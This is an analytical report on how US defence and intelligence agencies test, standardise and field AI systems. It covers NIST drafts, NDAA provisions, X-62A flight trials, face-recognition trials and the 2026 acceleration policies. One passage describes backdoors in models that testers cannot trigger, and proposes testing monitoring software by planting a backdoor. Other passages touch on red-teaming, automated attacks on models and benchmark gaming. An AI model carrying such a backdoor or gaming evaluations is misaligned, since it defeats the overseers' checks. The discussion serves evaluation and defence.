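The full versions got clearly higher scorecard totals. Trust was higher too, but of the four comparisons in the table, only the officers' answers to the 12-item questionnaire showed a statistically significant difference. With the full version, officers took two seconds longer over each decision and analysts wrote slightly worse reports, but neither difference in performance was significant. Only 23 analysts finished the READIT study, so it could have missed a fairly large effect. The Facewise result is harder to dismiss because it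 rests on 146 officers.

The program in Facewise was right on about 60% of the hard pairs and more than 95% of the easy ones. On an even mix, it would have scored about 78% alone. The officers, who had the program's answers as well as their own judgment, scored no higher with either version.

Officers rated the full version of Facewise more accurate than the other version, 2.82 against 2.42, although both used the same algorithm. The full version's details page included the program's performance on the developers' data, presumably the 95% that the algorithm had achieved in earlier tests. That figure was correct for familiar data but didn't apply to the cases where officers most needed help. An officer who looked it up while trying to tell two siblings apart would have greatly overestimated the program's accuracy.

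People who gave a system a high scorecard total also tended to trust it. The link was moderate among officers and strong among analysts. But they filled in the scorecard and the trust form in one sitting, so a good general impression of the system could have raised both scores.

More trust helps only when the system is reliable. Salehi and colleagues recall that in the Iraq war, the Patriot missile system's software misidentified allied jets as enemy aircraft. Its operators approved the recommendation to fire, killing American and British pilots. The study didn't check whether people trusted Facewise more when it was right than when it was wrong. If the extra information had helped them do that, they would probably have made noticeably better decisions.

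This result counts against labels as a way to improve decisions, but it doesn't test standards at every stage. The experiment changed what users saw but not the model, whereas standards for data and design should change the model itself. A fair test, which nobody seems to have run, would have one team build a system under such standards and another build it without them, then compare the two systems on unfamiliar data.

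### NIST's drafts

NIST tests finished models in its AITE program and also drafts standards for the other stages of development. In March 2025 it began a pilot project on "zero drafts", early texts that standards organizations can take up and revise. After asking the public for ideas, NIST chose two topics: documentation of models and datasets, and TEVV.

The documentation draft lists the fields that a model's or dataset's documentation should or could include. Developers who followed it would produce datasheets and model cards that a buyer could compare line by line. NIST intends these documents for the public, so an agency with a classified dataset would need a restricted version.

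The TEVV draft is at an earlier stage; NIST released an outline in July 2025. The draft would define terms that people often confuse, such as "testing" and "evaluation", and help an organization choose methods that suit its purposes and its system's stage of development. A method that suits a prototype could therefore be wrong for a system already in service. Both zero drafts may change substantially if standards organizations adopt them.

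NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a narrower document, NIST AI 800-2, on how to run automated benchmarks of language models and AI agents. NIST took comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The draft is a voluntary standard for tests rather than for the systems being tested, and is meant to make results valid and repeatable.

The broadest document is NIST AI 200-2, a draft that NIST released on August 7, 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a method by which organizations can build their own assessments. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages:

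1. Articulate and organize: state what the organization needs to know, and plan the evaluation around it.
2. Define and construct: decide what to measure and how.
3. Apply and measure: run the evaluation.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: work out what the results mean for the decision at hand.

The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". Blocks are NIST's term for pieces of information related to what the organization wants to measure. An agency wanting a missile classifier for an overhead sensor could start from that requirement and build an event from overhead images. The comment period closed on October 6, 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared.

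Blasch and colleagues wanted uniform ratings so that buyers could compare systems. By contrast, two agencies that follow TEVV-Athlon could end up with assessments that have nothing in common, but the results should be more relevant to each agency's own use.

The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Marks, a risk consultant, expects pressure to turn even this framework into a checklist, because auditors want evidence and executives want simple results. The scorecard is easy to game in this way. Salehi and colleagues raised Facewise's ratings on all nine standards by adding features and information to the interface, without improving the face-matching algorithm.

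### What Congress has required

Two sections of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 would make some standards compulsory within the government. Section 1533, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), sets four deadlines for the Defense Department. The department had to create an assessment team by June 1, 2026, and must choose organizations to lead on each area of AI use by January 1, 2027. The team must finish its assessment framework by June 1, 2027, and the department must use it to assess every major AI system by January 1, 2028. It is not publicly known whether the department met the first deadline.

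The framework must cover more than a final test, with requirements for documenting a model's development, for security and for how often to revalidate the model. It must also let the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, which would avoid some repeated work.

The definition of a "major" system leaves a large gap, however. A major system must have at least 500 users a year, affect an information system whose failure or compromise would do serious harm, and not be solely for research or testing. The Air Force's experimental program would have been exempt, and so would a targeting tool used by forty specialists, even though the tool's mistakes could kill people. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating any model the department considers in future, but only major systems must be assessed by 2028.

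Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* (ETO AGORA), the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set testing standards in proportion to risk for common uses, such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images. The officer must also set standards for secure computing environments, at one or more levels of classification, where agencies can test models before they buy them. This would meet part of the need for a classified test bed. But the section sets no deadline, and the agencies have announced no progress.

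The Pentagon may lack the staff for its share of the work. Section 1533 requires its Chief Digital and AI Office to lead the team. In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how that office oversees the responsible use of AI. The division in charge of that oversight had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

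GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in service. GAO warned that ten cases can't represent the 378 the department had counted. Still, the answers suggest that an AI policy can have little effect on individual projects.

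Staff of the Chief Digital and AI Office have helped design a way to connect evidence from different stages of development. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose that developers start from the claim that the system will do its job, within its defined scope, without unacceptable risk. Developers then collect evidence throughout the system's life, from records of the training data to security tests, and set out an argument for how it supports the claim. Without this, separate reviews can miss faults that fall between them. For example, a security team might check a robot's software and a safety board its mechanical parts, while nobody checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. Kapusta and colleagues think clear requirements would also speed up fielding, because developers would know in advance what they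 had to prove.

### Does documentation cure dependence on one source?

The main objection to this paperwork is that it can reveal a weakness without fixing it. A datasheet for the Air Force program would have shown that every training image came from one sensor at an oblique angle. Anyone planning to use an overhead sensor could have spotted the problem in minutes, before the trial, but the program would still have had no overhead images to train on.

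An accurate datasheet can also miss the problem. Readers of a list of the vehicles, angles and scenes in Shaya's training images would have had no warning that the network used the ground as a shortcut, unless the list also recorded which vehicles stood on which ground. The people who write a datasheet have to know what to record, and they usually don't expect shortcuts.

Supporters of standards can reply that good records let an agency control how it uses a flawed model. For example, Shaya's rule for sending images from unfamiliar angles to an analyst works only if someone has recorded the angles of the reference images. The model gets no better at recognizing vehicles from above, but the operator no longer relies on it to do so.

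A data standard could also require more than disclosure, such as training images from at least two sensors or several viewing angles. It would take experiments to find out whether the extra sources reduce error enough to make the model less brittle. The requirement could also be impossible to meet, because extra images of a rare Chinese or Russian launcher, for example, may not exist. The agency would then have to waive the standard or do without the system.

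## The case for testing in the conditions of use

A model's documentation and benchmark scores don't show whether a particular crew can rely on it for a particular job. Supporters of testing in the conditions of use think a system can be shown to be safe only for a stated task, place and user. They would have tested the Air Force's target-recognition program with the overhead sensor and the analysts who were going to use it, however good its documentation was.

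### Khlaaf and Myers West's argument

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a detailed case for this view. They start from safety engineering, the discipline that deals with nuclear plants, aircraft and weapons. Its practitioners call a system safe if it doesn't harm people, the environment or important equipment beyond a tolerable level. That depends on where the system is and what people do with it, so engineers have no test for safety in general. The argument then goes like this:

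1. Society decides how much risk it will accept from a given use. Khlaaf and Myers West want legislatures, courts and the public to make this decision, not the companies that build AI.
2. Engineers turn that limit into requirements for one system in one operating environment.
3. Testers gather evidence that the system meets the requirements and does its job there. A structured argument from this evidence is called a safety case.
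4. General benchmarks use tasks that nobody derived from those requirements.
5. A good benchmark score therefore can't show that the system meets them, and can't justify military use.

They compare this with type certification in aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements and has no test for vehicles in general.

The second step can involve numbers. Engineers grade a protective function by how often it fails when it's needed. At the lowest of the four grades in Khlaaf and Myers West's table, it fails 1 to 10% of the time, and at the highest 0.001 to 0.01%. A simple calculation shows why the right grade depends on the setting:

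accidents per year = d × p

Here d is the number of dangerous situations per year and p is the chance that the protection fails in each. If society will tolerate one accident in 1,000 years, p can be as high as 1% at a site where danger arises once in ten years, but only 0.1% where it arises once a year. A device that fails 0.5% of the time is safe enough for the quieter site but not for the busier one, and a buyer couldn't tell which site it suits from tests of the device alone.

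Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, the term means staging an attack on an organization to see whether it can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, which they then train the model to avoid. If the testers have no particular use in mind, they can't tell which outputs matter. For example, a wrong map coordinate is a nuisance in a tourist guide but could kill people in a list of targets.

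Their main example is the war in Gaza. Citing press reports, they write that Israeli forces identified targets partly by using general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, despite evidence that such models do poorly in Arabic. Another program estimated the number of civilians in an area from cell phone data, so it missed people whose phones were switched off and children without phones. Errors also build up when one program's output feeds another. If transcription, translation and target matching were each right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in only 73% of cases.

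The core of this argument seems correct. A good general score can't justify a particular use, although a bad one can rule it out. Nobody needs a field trial to reject a translator that fails an ordinary Arabic test. Some of the supporting claims are too strong. Khlaaf and Myers West write that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data, but at its least familiar angle Shaya's radar network, though useless for targeting, was still right about nine times as often as chance. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because machines fail in different ways from people. This makes sense for setting a safety limit, but a commander who has to choose between a program and a tired analyst would still want to know which makes more mistakes.

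### Are there too many uses to specify?

A missile-warning device has one job, but a general-purpose language model might summarize reports, translate intercepts or do many other tasks. Nobody can write requirements for every use people will think of. If the military had to specify each use in advance, it might never approve such a model.

The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) examines AI testing for the Air Force. Speakers told its committee that requirements should reflect what operators need, but admitted that comprehensive ones are hard to write for software whose performance can change with every update. The committee also worried that, under rigid requirements, the Air Force might reject a system that did better than expected overall because it missed one narrow target.

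Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied computer vision to drone video, began by searching the military's existing databases of requirements for problems that such software could solve. This approach works for a tool with a recognizable purpose but helps less with a chatbot.

Khlaaf and Myers West could accept that the uses are too many to list and still conclude that the military shouldn't use a model for a dangerous task until someone has written the requirements for it. An agency could do this without specifying every use. It would list the tasks in which a mistake could kill someone, test the model separately for each, and forbid its use for any unlisted task that carries the same risk. Drafting a memo would need only light checks. The weak point is enforcement, because staff with access to a capable model will find new uses for it, and some will be dangerous in ways the agency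 didn't foresee.

### What the National Academies recommended

The committee's main conclusion was that AI needs "radically deeper" integration among designers, testers and operators than older equipment does. The Air Force can specify an aircraft's performance during design and measure it later. The committee points out that an AI model usually doesn't learn by itself in the field, but engineers may retrain it on new data, and then someone has to check that it still does everything it did before. The model also receives noisy and corrupted data in service, and theory is little help in predicting how it will respond.

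According to the National Academies, developmental tests on withheld data can reveal some attacks on a model, and operational tests can reveal the effects of the environment. Neither is likely to find a backdoor if the testers don't know its trigger. For that case, the committee suggests testing the software that monitors the model. Testers would plant a backdoor of their own, trigger it, and check whether the software detects it.

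The committee also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change AI testing across the department. In 2022 the Air Force had given the commander of its 96th Operations Group the additional role of chief of AI test and operations, but not that authority. The committee wanted a general or senior civilian with a budget and the power to act. It pointed to the success of a 2015 study that had recommended putting one person in charge of experimentation. The Air Force gave the job to a general and chartered a new group under that general before the study ended, and the group was still at work years later.

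Since the study, the Pentagon has moved in the direction the committee wanted, though mostly in guidance and plans. It issued a manual on sequestered data in 2024 and a guidebook on developmental testing in 2025. Its operational testing office now plans to merge the phases of testing, as the committee's conclusion implies it should. The Air Force doesn't seem to have announced a testing chief with the powers the committee described.

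### What testers lose between phases

The company that builds a system tests it first, then government developmental testers do, and then a separate organization runs the operational test. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) explains how knowledge is lost between these stages. One of the researchers works in the Pentagon's operational test office.

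Their example is a program that finds people and vehicles in drone video. Its developers would normally judge it by its F1 score, which combines missed targets and false detections:

F1 = 2T / (2T + F + M)

T is the number of correct detections, F the number of false ones and M the number of misses. When the researchers mapped the errors, they found that most were near the edges of the picture. The F1 score doesn't show this. Suppose a program finds 900 of 1,000 targets with no false detections. Its F1 is 0.95 whether the 100 misses are scattered at random or all lie along one edge. An operational tester who knew about the edges would fly the drone so that targets entered from the side. A tester with only the score wouldn't think to do this, and might pass a program that misses each vehicle just as it comes into view.

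A company developing a model usually keeps its detailed test results private because they are proprietary. The military, in turn, may have mission data that would improve the model but can't share them for security reasons. Seif and colleagues recommend that developers pass on summaries such as error maps, and that everyone record how realistic each test was. Analysts could then combine the results of all the tests, giving more weight to those closest to real use. Statistical methods for this exist in fields such as materials design, but researchers still have to adapt them to AI.

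The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has adopted the goal. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office promises "more extreme measures" to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. It wants to collect data from all three, and from the first operational use of early versions. These plans are for the coming year and depend on companies' willingness to hand over data.

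### The X-62A: from simulation to flight

The best-documented attempt to test learned software in real conditions uses the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16. The Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California has modified the aircraft so that experimental software can fly it. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, that software had to fight other aircraft at close range.

The software learned by trial and error in "billions" of simulated runs and consistently beat human pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. But the simulated jet had no structural limits, so the software could win with a maneuver that would break a real jet. The developers added the limits before the first flight. Teams ran their software in pure simulation, then in simulation with real hardware connected, and only then in the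 air, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025), an Air Force test pilot's account of the field.

The Air Force flew AI on the jet 12 times between December 1 and 16, 2022, for DARPA's program and one of its own. The opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but mentions "some differences" from the simulations without describing them. Engineers could switch from one team's software to another's within minutes. They could also correct a program after a flight and fly it again within hours, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*.

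By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers, then moved on to offensive, nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, a pace few safety engineers would normally allow.

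They could allow it because a safety system separate from the AI protected the jet. The system, which dates from the 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, told The Air Current, an aviation news service, that each test was therefore no riskier "than just normally flying an F-16". Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The automatic system could still have disconnected it when the jet approached a limit, and the announcement gives no count of such cases. The results of the fights are classified, so the public doesn't know whether the AI won.

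An abrupt handover has a cost, because it ends the test. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a gentler method on the same jet in September 2024. Their software continually works out what would happen if the aircraft broke off into a level 180-degree turn, and calls the remaining safety margin h. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for that turn:

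command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × turn, where λ = e^(−β × max(0, h))

λ is close to 0 when the margin is large, leaving the pilot in full control, and reaches 1 when the margin runs out and the turn takes over. The constant β sets how close to the limit the pilot can get before the software interferes much. In five flights with 14 test points, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes, although the g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft takes a moment to respond. They designed the method for AI pilots too, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot.

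The dogfights involved real flying but left out a large part of real combat. Search points out that the AI didn't have to find its opponent with sensors, which might produce megabits of data per second. Instead, it received the other aircraft's state directly as fewer than 100 numbers, which no enemy will supply. The tests therefore showed that learned software can handle a fighter jet, but they provided little evidence about whether it can recognize objects in sensor data, the task at which the Air Force's targeting program failed.

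In 2025, students at the school and engineers from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin trained dozens of AI programs to evade missiles. They varied the simulated conditions at random, hoping that the range would include real conditions. The best programs advanced through increasingly realistic simulations, and at least five flew on the X-62A, in about six flights, the magazine Aerospace America reports. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, according to The Aviationist (2026). The missiles in these flights were simulated. Most of the maneuvers looked familiar, but to go left, one program rolled right and pushed the nose over, leaving the crew floating in their seats. A simulation might record that as a successful turn, but a person in the cockpit could also report that it was extremely unpleasant, which would matter if AI ever flew with a crew on board.

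The X-62A's AI first used a sensor in April 2026. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes eight flights in which the AI took live data from an infrared sensor and made 27 intercepts of a real T-38 jet. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler says that the team finished the ground tests in three months and that radar comes next. The X-62A is still a development aircraft, but the Air Force has a separate project, VENOM, to test autonomy on ordinary F-16s with the equipment that combat units use.

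### The Maryland Test Facility: people as part of the test

At the Department of Homeland Security's Maryland Test Facility, volunteers walk through mock checkpoints while commercial biometric systems try to photograph them and recognize their faces or irises. Dealing with the public is the hard part for these systems. The testers measure the camera, the software and people's behavior together, whereas a benchmark of existing photographs measures only the software.

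Test conditions can change the results. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) analyzed a trial in which eleven systems each photographed 363 volunteers. The same matching algorithm scored all the pictures, so differences between systems reflected how each one took its pictures. People with darker skin took longer to get through, and their pictures matched their earlier photographs less well. But the effect on matching varied between systems and almost vanished in the most accurate one. An agency that tested only the algorithm might have blamed it for a problem that a better camera could mostly solve.

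In 2020 the facility tested systems on 582 volunteers with and without face masks, a condition no developer had planned for a year earlier. The department announced that the median system identified about 93% of people without masks but only 77% with them. The best system fell from about 100% to 96%. Systems that perform almost equally well on bare faces can therefore differ widely when conditions change, and an airport would want to know that before buying one. The volunteers are still easier to identify than real travelers, who may be late for a flight or have a reason to hide who they are.

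### Few trials, scarce ranges and slow results

NIST's public safety test has 3,000 trials, and a computer can repeat all of them overnight. The X-62A's infrared tests produced 27 intercepts, too few to establish a low failure rate. According to Search, DARPA's dogfighting program cost tens of millions of dollars and took years of work with specialized equipment and hundreds of experts. The program also relied on one unique aircraft, while the Air Force plans to buy more than a thousand drones to fly alongside its fighters.

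Places to test are short as well. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the same annual report, warns that modern weapons, American and foreign, have outgrown the airspace over the test ranges. It asks for several things that AI tests in particular would need:

- stand-ins for enemy unmanned systems that stay up to date, and safe places to operate many at once
- a credible simulated range where developers can test autonomous systems with their real hardware and software
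- staff who can collect and analyze enough data to measure the performance and risks of AI, at a time when the test workforce has been shrinking

Simulation can supplement a few live trials, and DOT&E accepts that live tests of every combat scenario are impossible. But someone has to check each simulation against reality, and adversaries now develop weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated models of them. Intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programs. DARPA's simulated dogfights show the risk of relying on an unchecked simulation, because the simulated jet appeared to fight very well but had no structural limits.

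Delay may be the most serious drawback. The ground tests for the X-62A's April flights took up to three months, which the Air Force regards as fast. If a supplier updated its model every month, testers on that schedule would finish testing each version after the supplier had replaced it. They could freeze the model until the tests ended, but then crews would go without improvements that might be ready to use.

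## The case for fielding quickly and testing in use

Supporters of fast fielding think the military should check a new model briefly, put it into service and keep testing it there, because a supplier may replace the model before long tests end.

They point out that waiting also causes mistakes, because crews keep using the older model in the meantime. Suppose crews use a model r times a day, the old version is wrong in a share a of uses and the new one in a share b, and testing takes T days. Then

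extra mistakes from waiting = r × T × (a − b)

If the current system makes mistakes in 10% of uses and a new model would make them in 6%, then at 1,000 uses a day, holding the new model back for 90 days of testing leads to 3,600 avoidable mistakes. The delay does more harm if a rival is fielding its own AI in the meantime. Some faults also appear only when people use a system. An AI pilot left the X-62A's crew floating in their seats even though it had already passed a series of simulations.

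One weakness in the argument is that nobody can tell whether a − b is positive without a test. If the new version is wrong 12% of the time, fielding it at once adds 1,800 mistakes. Comparing two versions on the same cases might take only days, though, so supporters of speed can accept a short test. The formula also counts every mistake equally, even though an analyst can correct a bad summary but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building.

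### The AI Acceleration Strategy

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made speed official policy with the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum from the Department of War (2026) (the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense). He calls military AI a race and argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI's behavior matches what people want from it. The memorandum includes no estimate of either risk.

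Its best-known rule requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models on the market) within 30 days of their public release. This must be "a primary procurement criterion" in future purchases.

Hegseth also wants to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing and certification. He seems to see testing itself as an obstacle, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though the grammar also allows him to mean obstacles to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. It can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons, but it could presumably waive the Pentagon's rules on sequestered data, which are in a department manual.

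The strategy replaces long tests with "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try a system and report back within days, and developers push out updates. The Chief Digital and AI Office must measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions, and project funding will largely depend on these figures. Heavy use is weak evidence of quality, because users can misjudge a system's accuracy. The airport officers in Salehi and colleagues' study rated one version of a face-matching tool more accurate than another, although both used the same algorithm. Effects on missions would be better evidence, but the strategy doesn't define them.

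Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" and gave each six months to produce a first demonstration. One, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for work that extends to "kill chain execution", which means finding and striking targets. The case for speed is much stronger for GenAI.mil, where mistakes mostly waste time, than for Agent Network.

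### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, requires agencies to make frontier models broadly available "without delay", but it also makes assurance one of its four pillars. All AI that agencies adopt must be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions", which is nearly the opposite of brittleness.

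Agencies must apply "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" (TEVV). The defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had until October 3, 2026 to submit standardized TEVV methods for national security AI for review. Agencies would publish these only "where appropriate", so some may stay classified. A separate plan for computing facilities, due in early September, should include "an AI test range for national security use cases" if Congress provides the money.

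Trump blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Agencies therefore had 120 days to change their purchasing to allow "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". They must also make sure that no company can disable a system, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

These clauses follow a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Having several vendors protects the military if one withdraws or refuses a job. It may protect less against errors, since models trained on similar data could make the same mistakes. The ban on unapproved changes helps testers, because earlier test results would be meaningless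 if a vendor could quietly alter a model.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials disagree about how much to expect from the memorandum. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks it treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that the Trump administration will carry out the memorandum's accountability provisions.

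### What testing in use requires

Using a model in the field tests it only if someone records what it does, notices when it gets worse, checks each new version, and can bring back the old one.

A useful log records the input, the version of the model, its answer and stated confidence, and what the operator then did. Someone also has to record, often much later, whether the answer was right. In war this is the hardest information to get. If nobody checks what was in a building after a strike, any mistake will be missing from the log.

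Drift is a gradual loss of performance as conditions change. A drift alarm can monitor the model's inputs, as Shaya's rule for unfamiliar radar angles does. This takes little work because nobody needs to know the right answers. But it will miss a concept shift, such as the move of missiles into civilian trucks, because the images look the same as before. An alarm that monitors the error rate would catch this if people keep checking a sample of the model's answers.

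The Federation of American Scientists, whose proposal predates the strategy, wants the Pentagon to run benchmarks before it awards a contract and throughout a model's service. The benchmarks would differ by region, so a model for the Indo-Pacific would be tested under different conditions from one for Europe. They would measure a model's accuracy, speed, resistance to manipulation and compliance with the rules of engagement. The federation acknowledges that experts don't agree on how often to repeat such tests, and asks the Pentagon to study the question.

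Every update also needs a fresh benchmark, because a model that is better on average can still be worse at a particular job. The size of the benchmark limits what testers can see. Suppose accuracy falls from p to q. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, testers need about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

cases for each version. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 680 cases, and a fall from 90% to 89% takes about 14,700. Testers can manage with fewer if both versions answer the same cases. Even so, a small benchmark will miss a small decline, and several small declines in a row can add up to a large one.

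Nobody could do this testing by hand for every model and every update. On March 11, 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to automate it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) quotes the solicitation for the program, named MYSTIC DEPOT. A harness is software that gives test cases to a model and scores its answers. This one would connect to any vendor's model, take in new models automatically and keep monitoring them. It would run on unclassified networks, on classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

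The two agencies also want to know how models perform when communications are poor, so the harness must simulate "operational stress and network degradation". It must also run automated attacks on the models and compare the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, adds that scores must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies want benchmarks that vendors can't easily game, with baselines from open models.

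A harness like this could make a 30-day deadline much less reckless, since testers could run a new model through thousands of government test cases on the day it came out. But the conditions would still be controlled. The harness could simulate a jammed radio link, but its benchmarks would not include a decoy that an enemy invented last week. Cases like that would have to come from logs, so testing would require both the harness and the logs.

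When a new version fails, operators need to go back to the old one, which is simple if the government holds a copy. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, it may have retired the old version, so the contract has to guarantee continued access. The AI Acceleration Strategy helps by requiring modular designs, which let the military replace one component without the main contractor's support. Someone also needs the authority to order the change at short notice.

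### More vendors, few evaluators

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, doubt that the Pentagon can do this work. Jordan Kane advised Congress and the Pentagon on lessons from Afghanistan, and Hamza Chaudhry leads work on AI and national security at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. They argue that the Pentagon removed old barriers without building the capacity to evaluate what came through, though they aren't opposed to speed and consider the removal long overdue.

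Kane and Chaudhry write that NSPM-11 names no office for assurance and directs no money to it. They are right about the money but only partly right about the office. The memorandum names the officials who must write the TEVV methods and a joint assurance strategy, but it doesn't assign anyone to test each new model by those methods. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute a one-month deployment rule to the memorandum, but that rule comes from the January strategy and isn't in the memorandum's published text.

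Staffing is the best evidence for advocates of fielding quickly. The Pentagon office that was improving its evaluation of AI in the spring of 2026 lost people to a resignation program and a return-to-office order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) by about half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Meanwhile, on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

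If each of the eight vendors updates one model every three months, evaluators will have 32 versions a year to test. The Federation of American Scientists wants to double the existing $10 million budget for testing and research to $20 million. Even if all of that went to these evaluations, it would provide $625,000 per version, and the Federation warns that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions.

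Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed the July deadline for the pace-setting projects' demonstrations and had made no statement about the projects' status. They add that it had also failed to set up the sandbox task force and the assessment team that Congress required. The delay suggests that orders to hurry can't replace staff and computers, though it doesn't show that fast fielding is dangerous.

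Their most worrying example is Maven, which now helps choose targets. In tests by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. No newer figures are public, and the software may have improved a great deal since. Kane and Chaudhry write that in the US campaign against Iran, Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If 5% of those had been wrong, the list would have contained about 50 wrong targets before a daily review of the logs could find a pattern.

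Operators will find such faults only if they have time to look. People who reviewed the suggestions of Israel's Lavender targeting system spent about 20 seconds on each, according to a press investigation that Kane and Chaudhry cite and that the Israeli military partly disputes. Some faults also lie outside the model. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence on a US strike on an Iranian school points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, which a log of the model's answers alone wouldn't reveal.

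The Pentagon defends fielding quickly with Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is the greater risk. For practical support, it can point to the planned harness and to DOT&E's intention to collect data from the first operational use of early versions. The Army has also sped up accreditation, the security approval of new software. It launched Project Gatekeeper for this purpose in October 2026 and plans to add frontier models to speed up the security testing, according to Mitchell (2026) in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*.

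Accreditation can take 12 to 18 months. Kane and Chaudhry would welcome a faster process and want provisional approval to become normal for models that change often. But accreditation only establishes whether software endangers the network, and they would not relax the separate check on whether it does its job. A model that has never shown its accuracy against human analysts, they write, "has no business in a targeting cell". That distinction seems right, and the case for fielding most office software quickly still stands.

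### What Congress might require

Members of Congress have proposed putting the 30-day target into law. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a subcommittee's proposals from May 2026. Section 1512 would require the Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a framework for deploying AI within 30 days of its public availability. The framework would include adversarial testing of the models, continuous monitoring, and a registry of each system's versions, performance and security, and it would have to comply with existing testing rules.

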